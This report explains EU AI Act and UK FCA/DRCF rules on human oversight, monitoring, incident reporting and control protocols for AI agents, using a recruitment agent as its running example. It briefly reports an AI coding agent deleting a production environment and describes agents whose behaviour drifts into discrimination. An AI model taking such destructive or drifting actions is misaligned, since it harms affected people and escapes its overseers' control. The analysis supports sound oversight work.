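# Regulatory requirements for AI oversight and standard control protocols as evidence of compliance

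## Background on the rules, the parties and control protocols

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require organisations to monitor the AI systems they use, assign competent people to oversee them, keep records, and stop a system when something goes wrong. The European Union has gone furthest in turning these duties into technical standards. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its duties for high-risk systems.

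The Act follows the pattern of European product-safety law, in which legislators set general requirements, companies show that the products they sell meet them, and public authorities police the market. How much a company has to show depends on the risk. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* describes four risk levels, from nine banned practices, such as social scoring, down to systems with minimal or no risk. High-risk systems are one level below the bans and have uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or medical devices, where a failure can harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies may sell and use them only under certain conditions. One is human oversight, which means that assigned people can understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system while it is in use.

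### The recruitment agent

As an example, a software company builds an AI agent for recruitment on another company's language model and sells it under its own brand. A retail chain buys the agent to fill jobs in its shops and connects it to its applicant database and email system. The agent reads each application, compares it with the job description, ranks the candidates and sends rejections to those at the bottom of the list. The chain's recruiters choose whom to interview from the top.

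An AI agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with external tools, without human approval of each step. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act does not define the term. The Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to a list of technology codes for outside assessors, also without defining it. The Act still covers agents, because they meet every element of its definition of an AI system, and it regulates AI systems by their use. In Nannini and colleagues' example, an agent that screens CVs falls under the full set of high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes falls only under transparency duties, even though the two may share the same architecture.

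Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection, including systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (wording from artificialintelligenceact.eu). The agent does this, so it is a high-risk system.

Worked examples on the European Commission's page *Employment* suggest that the retail chain could not avoid the high-risk label by having recruiters check the rankings. In one example, users of a matching and ranking tool keep full discretion to review and override its output, but the Commission still treats the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In another, human review is formally part of a background check, but in practice the tool's risk score heavily influences who advances. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note published by the legal directory Legal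 500, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification take the same position: high-risk systems must have human oversight, and having it does not take a system out of the high-risk group. The software company also cannot avoid the label by excluding recruitment in its terms of use while its marketing promotes the product to recruiters.

The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks. The Commission's examples include tools that schedule interviews or send emails acknowledging applications. A company that sold only those functions could rely on the exemption if it documented its assessment and registered the system. The exemption clearly does not cover an agent that ranks and rejects applicants. The treatment of borderline cases may still change, because the Commission had not adopted the final guidelines when Legal 500 published its note.

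### The parties

The software company is the provider. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The retail chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. These roles depend on what each company does, so they can change. If the retail chain put its own brand on the agent or modified it substantially, it would become a provider, with a provider's duties. It would also become a provider if it took a general office assistant that was not high-risk and used it to rank applicants.

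The company that provides the language model has separate duties, which concern the model and not the recruitment agent. It must supply technical documentation, and the software company must take the model's known limitations into account in its own risk management. The Omnibus also requires written agreements with suppliers of models, tools and components. These requirements matter for oversight because the software company can hardly explain the agent's behaviour to the retail chain if it knows little about the model.

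Standards bodies translate the Act's general wording into technical requirements. The Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes them with contributions from more than 1,000 experts. Once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it gains a legal presumption of conformity.

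Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets the legal requirements. For some systems, an outside auditor, which the Act calls a notified body, must take part. According to recital 43 of the Omnibus, this currently applies to only one of the uses in Annex III, biometric systems. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislators give their reasons.) The software company will therefore assess its own recruitment agent. An auditor may still examine the agent if a customer asks for it or the company wants a certificate, but the Act does not require an independent check before sale.

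That leaves much of the outside scrutiny to the authorities after the agent is on the market. A national market surveillance authority supervises the agent. If the developer of the language model had sold the agent, the Commission's AI Office would in most cases supervise it instead, but the retail chain would stay under national supervision. National bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also request documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may ask the provider or the deployer for it. Both companies therefore need records that someone who wasn't involved can understand.

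### Why regulators ask for oversight during use

A provider tests a system before release against its intended purpose and the conditions it expects, but some risks only appear after release. *Recital 93*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that risks can stem from how people use a system as well as from its design, and that deployers are best placed to notice those the developers did not foresee. For example, the software company may have tested its agent on applications for office jobs, while the retail chain hires shop staff, many of whom may have gaps in their employment history. An agent that treats such gaps as a weakness would reject good candidates, and the original tests would not have revealed the fault. *Recital 91*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies duties for deployers by the need to monitor performance "in a real-life setting".

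The European Commission's *Recital 155* says providers should collect experience from the use of their systems so that they can correct problems in good time. It mentions systems that continue to learn after sale and systems that interact with other AI systems. It also covers the reporting of serious incidents, which include infringements of fundamental-rights law, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment agent could count as one even though nobody is physically hurt.

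Agents strengthen the case for oversight during use. A system that only produces text leaves the next step to a person, whereas an agent can send an email itself, evaluate the result and may adjust its plan. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. This is a legal interpretation rather than a ruling, but it has a basis in the Act's text. An unplanned change that affects compliance counts as a "substantial modification" of the system, and a provider that cannot trace changes cannot tell whether one has occurred.

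*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use" (quoted from the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### What a control protocol contains

A control protocol is a documented procedure that specifies which actions of an AI system are limited, watched, reviewed or stopped, by whom or what, and under which conditions. The Act does not use the term, but much of what it requires for oversight would be written into such a protocol. A simple protocol for the recruitment agent might look as follows.

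It begins with limits on what the agent may do. The agent may read applications, write scores, and send one approved rejection letter to people who applied for an open job. It may not delete an application or change the job criteria. In Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, the legislators call for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. Instructing the language model to behave well would be a weak constraint, because the model may not follow the instruction. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to restrict an agent's access rights outside the model. For example, the email system could refuse every message except the approved letter, whatever the model does.

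For monitoring, a program could track the share of applicants the agent rejects each day and alert a named manager when the share jumps. Review is more selective. Before a rejection email is sent, a recruiter might check the decision if the candidate meets the formal requirements in the job advertisement. The manager must also be able to stop the agent by halting all outgoing email, and someone must have decided beforehand what happens to the waiting applications. The system records the limits in force, the alerts, the reviewers' decisions and every stop, with times and names.

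The provider and the deployer have to write this protocol together, because only the software company can build the stop function and only the retail chain can decide which manager is on duty to use it. If they write their parts separately, an alert may go to a mailbox that nobody reads. A standardised protocol reduces this problem because its steps and required records follow a published standard that different organisations can apply and outsiders can check.

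### Coverage, performance and proof

A protocol can be judged on whether it covers what the law requires, whether it works, and whether an outsider can verify that it works. Doing well on one of these is little evidence of doing well on the others.

To check coverage, someone compares the protocol with the legal text and looks for duties without a matching step. If the recruitment agent's protocol applies controls to the rejection emails but not to the rankings, it has a gap, because a low rank can keep an applicant from getting the job even if a recruiter signs the letter.

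A protocol's performance has to be measured. Suppose the retail chain's protocol includes human review, but one recruiter approves 300 rejections in an hour. At twelve seconds per case, the recruiter will probably miss most of the agent's mistakes. The only way to find out is to count how many wrong rejections the recruiter catches.

To prove compliance, an organisation needs compliance evidence, meaning records, test results and documents that it can show to an authority or auditor. A recruiter who carefully corrects the agent every day but keeps no record of the corrections oversees it well but cannot prove it. The opposite problem, records without careful oversight, is probably more common, because people can easily sign off every case without paying attention, and their signatures are easily mistaken for evidence that they did.

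*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the resulting dilemma between checklists, which are simple but potentially ineffective, and empirical tests, which take considerable resources because people oversee AI systems in so many different contexts. A checklist can settle most questions of coverage but cannot show whether the recruiter notices errors. An empirical test can show this for the retail chain, but its result may not hold for a hospital that uses the same software.

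Some legal duties do not require a company to achieve a particular result. The Omnibus rewrote the duty on AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI sensibly. Companies must now take measures to support literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A record of the training offered may therefore provide much of the evidence a company needs. Article 14 is more demanding because it requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. A company that shows only that it appointed an overseer has not shown that the overseer can do this effectively.

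### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which gave the software company and the retail chain sixteen more months. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

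| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, including emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
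| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The legislators explain the delay in recital 40. Standards and other guidance were late, and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were set up late. The legislators thought this put the effective start of the duties at risk and could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified.

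The new dates are fixed, however, and apply even if the standards are late. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further extension. In recital 40 the legislators ask the Commission to have supporting measures in place in time, but the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, makes no exception if those measures are late. As of early 2026, CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards by the end of the year, which would leave companies about a year to apply them. Providers may have only three months to apply the guidance on monitoring after sale, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish it, along with a voluntary template for the monitoring plan, and the duties for the recruitment agent begin three months later.

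Systems already on the market can be exempt from the high-risk requirements. If the software company lawfully sells the first copy of its agent before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model after that date without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could be valuable for a machine that stays in production unchanged for ten years, but it is less useful to the seller of an AI agent, who may want to replace the underlying language model within months.

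## What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act divides oversight between the two companies in the recruitment example. Article 14 requires the software company to build an agent that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the retail chain to have suitable people oversee it. The evidence a company needs depends on the duty. Some duties require a feature, such as a stop button, which an inspector can find in the software. Others require a process, such as monthly checks, which the company has to carry out and document. A few require a result, such as the overseer understanding the agent's limits, which a company can hardly demonstrate without testing the overseer.

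### Article 14: an agent that people can oversee

Article 14(1) sets the general requirement that people can effectively oversee the system. In the European Commission's online text, it also calls for suitable user-interface tools. The word "effectively" implies a limited result. The software company has to show that a competent person could oversee the agent, but it does not have to guarantee that every customer's staff will. The paragraph sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so the retail chain should ask for the software company's test results, ideally from tests in which recruiters had to find planted errors. Without these results, the chain can only guess how many cases one recruiter can check in an hour.

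Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight is thus meant to supplement good training data and testing, and recruiters cannot compensate if these are missing. The provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A likely case is a busy recruiter who interviews the top five candidates and never opens the other applications, although the instructions require checking a sample of them.

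Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In either case, it must identify them before sale. For example, the software company could build in a 24-hour delay before rejection emails go out and ask the retail chain to have a recruiter check a sample during that time. A contract clause that makes the customer "responsible for human oversight" would probably not be enough, because it identifies no measure. Choosing the measures is mainly a process duty for the provider. To draw up a staff rota, the chain needs to know which decisions to check, how many, and what skills the work requires.

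The Act does not specify how much oversight each level of autonomy requires. Nannini and colleagues suggest deciding this for each action while the agent is running. Each action would get a risk profile based on the type of decision, which the system would combine with live data such as the model's confidence. Two rejections could therefore be treated differently. The agent might reject an unlicensed applicant for a driving job without human review, but refer an applicant with an unusual career to a recruiter. This would focus human attention where it is most useful, provided that the confidence values are reliable.

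Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that overseers must have. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables these abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | Type of duty | What the retail chain needs from the software company |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Feature and result | Known error patterns, and a display that shows the normal range of rejections |
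| (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | Result | Warnings in the interface, and training cases in which the agent is wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Result | An explanation of what a score means and which parts of the application affected it |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Feature | A control for moving candidates up the list, and a delay before emails go out |
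| (e) Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | Feature | A stop function that blocks outgoing email and keeps unprocessed applications |

An inspector can check the features in (d) and (e) quickly, but their results are harder to prove. Point (b) is also limited because it requires only that overseers remain aware of automation bias, and a recruiter can know about the bias and still approve every ranking. A provider that also wants to satisfy paragraph 1 should test whether its warnings change what recruiters do.

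If an agent sends rejection emails, the override in point (d) has to come before the email is sent. A recruiter can correct a ranking at any time, but nobody can unsend a rejection, and the applicant may accept another job the same day. Point (e) requires a safe state, which the provider has to define for its own product. For the recruitment agent, this could mean that no email goes out, no application is lost, and a recruiter can see which candidates are still waiting.

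Only paragraph 5 sets a number of reviewers. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. For recruitment, the Act leaves the number to the companies.

### Article 26: the duties of the retail chain

The European Commission's *Article 26* page, in a version from before the Omnibus, lists the deployer's duties. Paragraph 1 requires the chain to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the agent according to its instructions for use. How much work this process duty involves depends largely on how the software company writes the instructions. Almost any practice complies with an instruction to "review results carefully". If the instructions instead require a recruiter to open at least 20 low-ranked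 applications for each vacancy, the chain can plan the work and an authority can check whether anyone did it.

Paragraph 2 requires the chain to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The people assigned must actually be competent, and a certificate from a one-hour course is weak evidence of that. Authority is easier to check. A recruiter who needs a regional manager's approval to bring back a rejected candidate does not have it. To train them, the chain needs example cases from the software company, including some the agent got wrong, since only the company has seen the agent fail in tests. Support probably includes enough time, which the chain has to provide itself.

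Paragraph 3 lets the chain decide how to organise its own resources to implement the provider's oversight measures, but does not let it drop any of those measures. The chain may have a central team or individual shop managers carry out the measures.

Paragraph 4 requires the deployer to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. The chain writes the job descriptions and designs the application form. If the form has no field for informal work experience, the agent cannot consider it, and applicants who have worked in a family shop will look inexperienced. This duty comes close to requiring a result, and the chain can meet it only if the software company says what data the agent is designed to use and which groups of applicants it has been tested on.

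Paragraph 5 sets out the duties to monitor, suspend and report. The chain must monitor the agent according to the instructions for use and inform the provider where relevant. To do this, it needs to know what to measure and which values are normal, for example that the agent usually rejects between 50% and 70% of applicants for shop jobs. If the instructions do not include such figures, the chain will have to collect its own in the first months of use, when it has the least experience with the agent.

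The chain must stop using the agent once it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even without proof that the agent discriminates. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The duty to suspend requires a result, so the chain complies only if the agent actually stops running. The software company can supply a stop button, but not the recruiters needed to read applications by hand. A chain with several thousand applications a week and no fallback would have a strong reason to explain away the warning signs.

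If the chain identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the chain instead. Article 26 also requires the chain to keep logs and to tell applicants that it uses the agent, and sets a separate rule for financial institutions.

### Monitoring after sale, incident reports and fines

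The European Commission's *Article 72* page, which includes the Omnibus changes, requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime after sale. The data must allow them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The duty concerns process, and providers must follow a monitoring plan that is part of the technical documentation.

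The provider depends on its customers for this data, which "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The software company may be able to count rejections, but only the retail chain knows which candidates the recruiters brought back and who turned out to be good at the job. The two companies should therefore settle in their contract what data the chain sends and how often. The software company, for its part, can compare customers. A rise in rejections at one chain may be due to an unusual group of applicants, but a rise at ten chains in the same week is more likely due to a change in the agent.

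The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Normally it has at most 15 days, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. The limit is ten days if a person has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider without all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

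It is unclear from the Act's wording whether a deployer's delay counts against the provider's 15 days to report a serious incident. The provider would be wise to require in its contracts that deployers notify it within a day or two.

These deadlines work poorly for discrimination. If the agent unlawfully rejects nearly every applicant over 55, that could count as a serious incident. But each rejection looks ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares rejection rates by age. A company that never makes this comparison may never become aware of the incident, so the deadline may never start. The monitoring duties in Articles 26 and 72 should prevent this, but only if the monitoring plan includes the comparison.

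After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. For an agent, rewriting the language model's instructions or deleting stored memory could count as such an alteration. The software company therefore needs a way to preserve the faulty version while it stops the harm.

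The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for authorities and a way to hold providers, and to some extent users, accountable.

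artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report incidents, sixteen months before most of the high-risk duties. However, the rule that classifies recruitment systems as high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027, so until then the software company arguably has no high-risk system whose incidents it would have to report. A cautious provider might start reporting earlier.

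A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or, if it is an undertaking, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The maximum would be €60 million for a retail chain with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €300 million, since 3% of that is €9 million. The same maximum applies to breaches of providers' duties under Article 16, which include meeting Article 14. The Omnibus extended the fines to breaches of Article 25(2), on cooperation when a system gets a new provider, and Article 25(4), on agreements with suppliers.

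### What the Commission's guidelines settle

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, published in May 2026, a high-risk system remains high-risk even if it is subject to human review. The reason, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises it, is that human involvement cannot change the purpose or area for which a system is intended. This makes sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the requirement for effective oversight by adding human review that doesn't work.

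According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft would treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and would do the same for agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The software company could not split its product into a CV reader, a scoring tool and an email tool and claim that each performs only a minor task.

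The guidelines are not final. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of the year. There was no sign of a final version by early October 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also cover only classification, so a company can use them to find out whether its agent is high-risk, but not how many rejections a recruiter should check.

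The Commission has announced separate guidelines for those questions. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the work planned for 2026, including guidelines on the high-risk requirements, the obligations of providers and deployers, and substantial modification. None appears to have come out in final form by early October 2026, and the list contains no guidelines specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues also found none from the AI Office as of early 2026, and the Commission's help desk for the Act described its own considerations on agents as "only preliminary". AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a guideline on Article 14 on its website.

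### The dispute over agents

Researchers disagree about how well the Act fits AI agents. Nannini and colleagues think the legislators left out the word "agent" deliberately, and defined AI systems by what they do so that the definition would not need revising for each new architecture. Nannini and colleagues apply the definition's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" to agents that build up memory or adjust to feedback. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems connected to it and the people it affects, because these facts determine which rules apply.

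Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), of the AI governance organisation The Future Society, are more critical. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, they argue that the legislators could not have considered the risks of highly capable agents, which appeared after the Act was drafted. They accept that the Act applies to agents in principle, so the dispute is about whether its requirements work when applied to them.

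Their main criticism of Article 14 is that it treats halting an agent with a stop button as straightforward, although an agent may act faster than people can follow and may take actions that nobody can undo. An agent that has placed an order or made a payment may have no safe state to return to. As an example of the damage an agent can do, they cite Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which by their account deleted a production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage.

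This criticism is convincing for agents whose value depends on immediate action. It applies less to the recruitment agent, because the software company can hold rejection emails for a day and applicants can wait that long. Providers can often make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. The Act may in effect require them to do so, at the expense of some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

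Gardhouse and Oueslati also write that the Act presents oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, when control over agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automated logging. This criticism is only partly fair. The five abilities in Article 14 are all human abilities, but paragraph 3 also provides for measures built into the system, and the Act requires automatic logs elsewhere. Installing anomaly detection is clearly consistent with the Act, but the Act does not specify how good the detection has to be.

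Two of their other objections apply directly to recruitment. The Act's accuracy requirement presupposes that an output is correct or incorrect, but there is often no single correct ranking of 200 applicants for a shop job. Many private employers also do not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, in which a deployer examines how a system could affect people's rights. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider periodic assessments too infrequent for agents and would prefer continuous monitoring.

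The two papers are closest on behaviour that changes during use. Nannini and colleagues conclude that untraceable drift rules out compliance with existing requirements, which implies that a provider should not sell a high-risk agent that drifts in this way. Gardhouse and Oueslati find that the Act's robustness requirement focuses on technical redundancy and neglects failures such as gradually shifting objectives. If they are right, a provider could satisfy that requirement as written and still sell an agent that drifts. Both papers may be right, since an agent can pass a narrow robustness test and still fail the requirement for effective oversight.

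### Substantial modification and behavioural drift

In the amended text of the Act reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a substantial modification is a change to a system after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if only the current deployer continues to use the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which does not yet show the Omnibus amendments.

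*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the definition to a case much like the recruitment example. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. According to the paper, this is likely to be a substantial modification. Under Article 25, the retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to assess it. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

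CERRE then describes smaller changes that are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or change the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off in a menu the vendor provides. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. Each change can affect who gets an interview, and how it is classified depends largely on whether the provider anticipated it in the first assessment. Changes to human oversight can also matter. If the retailer halves the number of rejections its recruiters check, more errors may reach applicants even though the software stays the same.

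All these changes have a date and someone who made them, but drift often has neither. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps notes on the candidates whom recruiters invite, and uses them to score new applications. Over six months the recruiters prefer people who live near the shop, and the agent gives increasing weight to addresses. The software company hasn't released an update and the chain hasn't changed any settings, yet an application that would have reached the shortlist in January no longer does in July. If certain ethnic groups live mainly in other districts, the drift may also be discriminatory.

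It is hard to say when, or even whether, this became a "change to an AI system" under the definition. To decide whether the change was substantial, the software company would have to compare the agent's behaviour in July with the behaviour it assessed before sale. It cannot do this if it cannot reconstruct what the agent has stored and how this affects the scores. Nannini and colleagues emphasise the word "untraceable" for this reason.

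Article 43 offers a partial solution. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which arguably includes an agent that learns from stored notes, although neither the article nor the recital mentions memory. The software company could specify how far the rankings may move and check this every week by rerunning a fixed set of 200 test applications. If a ranking moved beyond the limit, the company would pause the agent and reassess it. The test would detect the problem with addresses only if the 200 applicants lived in different districts, so the company has to anticipate the likely kinds of drift.

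CERRE points out that a provider can reduce how often it must reassess a system by defining the scope of its first assessment broadly. A broader scope should also require more testing before sale, because a wide range of permitted behaviour is only acceptable if the whole range is safe. Since the software company assesses its own agent, no outside body checks beforehand whether the range is too wide. A new assessment can cost less than expected, because the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which CERRE cites, does not require a company to repeat tests for parts that a modification does not affect.

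A system's behaviour can also change because another system has changed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to warn of complications afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. The provider of the risk estimate releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The warning system now receives values outside the range its own provider tested, and may perform worse even though it has not been modified. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The recruitment agent could have the same problem if the retail chain feeds it the output of another company's CV reader.

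For general-purpose agents, even the intended purpose may be unclear. CERRE gives the example of an office assistant that has access to all of an organisation's systems and begins to contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that. A company becomes a provider when it changes a system's purpose, but CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to cases where nobody decided to make the change. The retail chain can reduce the risk by denying its office assistant access to the applicant database.

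## What financial, consumer and data protection regulators require

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a product and its intended purpose, whereas financial regulators supervise firms. A bank answers to them for a bad decision whether it came from a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AI agent, so nobody has to decide first whether the system is high-risk. But the bank gets no list of required features, so it has to work out for itself what adequate control of an agent looks like and then convince a supervisor.

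### The FCA holds firms and senior managers accountable

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA expects firms to show that they understand their systems, including how autonomous the systems are, what can go wrong and which controls they need, in normal operation and under stress.

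A bank might offer an agent that moves customers' savings to whichever account pays the most interest. On a normal day the agent makes a few hundred transfers, and a small team can review the unusual ones. If a rumour spreads that another bank is failing, the agent may try to move money for 50,000 customers within an hour. The bank has to know beforehand whether the agent will slow down, who can halt it, and what happens to half-complete transfers, which it would not learn from tests under normal conditions.

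The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the agent. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of AI in their part of the business, oversee it effectively and make sure problems reach the right people. UK rules already require firms to record which senior manager is responsible for each area, so the FCA knows whom to ask. If a firm breaks existing rules, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly, prosecute, or ban individuals from regulated work. The AI Act has no comparable rules making managers personally accountable.

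"Reasonable steps" is a standard of conduct, so a manager does not automatically breach it when an agent makes a mistake. The useful compliance evidence is a record of what the manager asked, what staff answered and what the manager decided. A manager who received a report that the savings agent had twice exceeded its transfer limit, and did nothing, would find it hard to show reasonable steps even if no customer lost money.

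A month earlier, the FCA had published examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring when their systems changed. The FCA expects firms to stress-test AI systems and keep fallback options.

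The FCA also wants reports of significant AI failures and near misses. If the savings agent prepares a transfer to the wrong account and a limit blocks it, no customer is harmed, but the event shows that the agent has a fault and that the control worked. A firm can report such events only if it records blocked actions as well as completed ones.

Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the October examples do not create new regulatory expectations, and firms may decide what is proportionate for them. A firm whose AI has little autonomy and much human involvement may conclude that parts of the guidance matter less. Many firms are probably still in this position. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents,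 but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. These results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

Firms must also prepare for their customers' agents. When an agent instructs a payment, the bank has to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. The FCA asks firms to consider whether to accept such payments at all, and what liabilities they would take on. Customers' agents are harder for a bank to control than its own, because the bank can't inspect them. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for the identity and delegated authority of agents.

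Supervising firms individually misses some risks, according to *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 report for the FCA's board. As firms and consumers delegate more to AI, risks shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system. If the savings agents of ten banks all respond to the same rumour, the combined transfers may still cause a run even if each bank has sensible limits. The review therefore says the FCA needs its own AI tools to detect such risks.

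### The joint statement on personal agents

The FCA is one of four members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The others are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. In autumn 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement on personal AI agents, which shop, book and deal with businesses for their users.

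The four regulators welcome these agents but warn that they may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They ask businesses to think about how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them, give it permission, and learn of commercial interests behind its recommendations. Businesses should also settle who is responsible when something goes wrong and how consumers can get it put right. The statement doesn't prescribe answers, so a company could comply with its wording by seriously discussing these questions. The legal obligations come from the consumer, financial and data protection laws that the regulators already enforce.

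In a letter to ministers dated 16 November 2026, the DRCF regulators were more definite about timing. They expect companies to meet the applicable requirements before launch and to assess later product changes against them, according to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta's personal agent Muse, launched in the UK that month, was an early case. Meta changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO.

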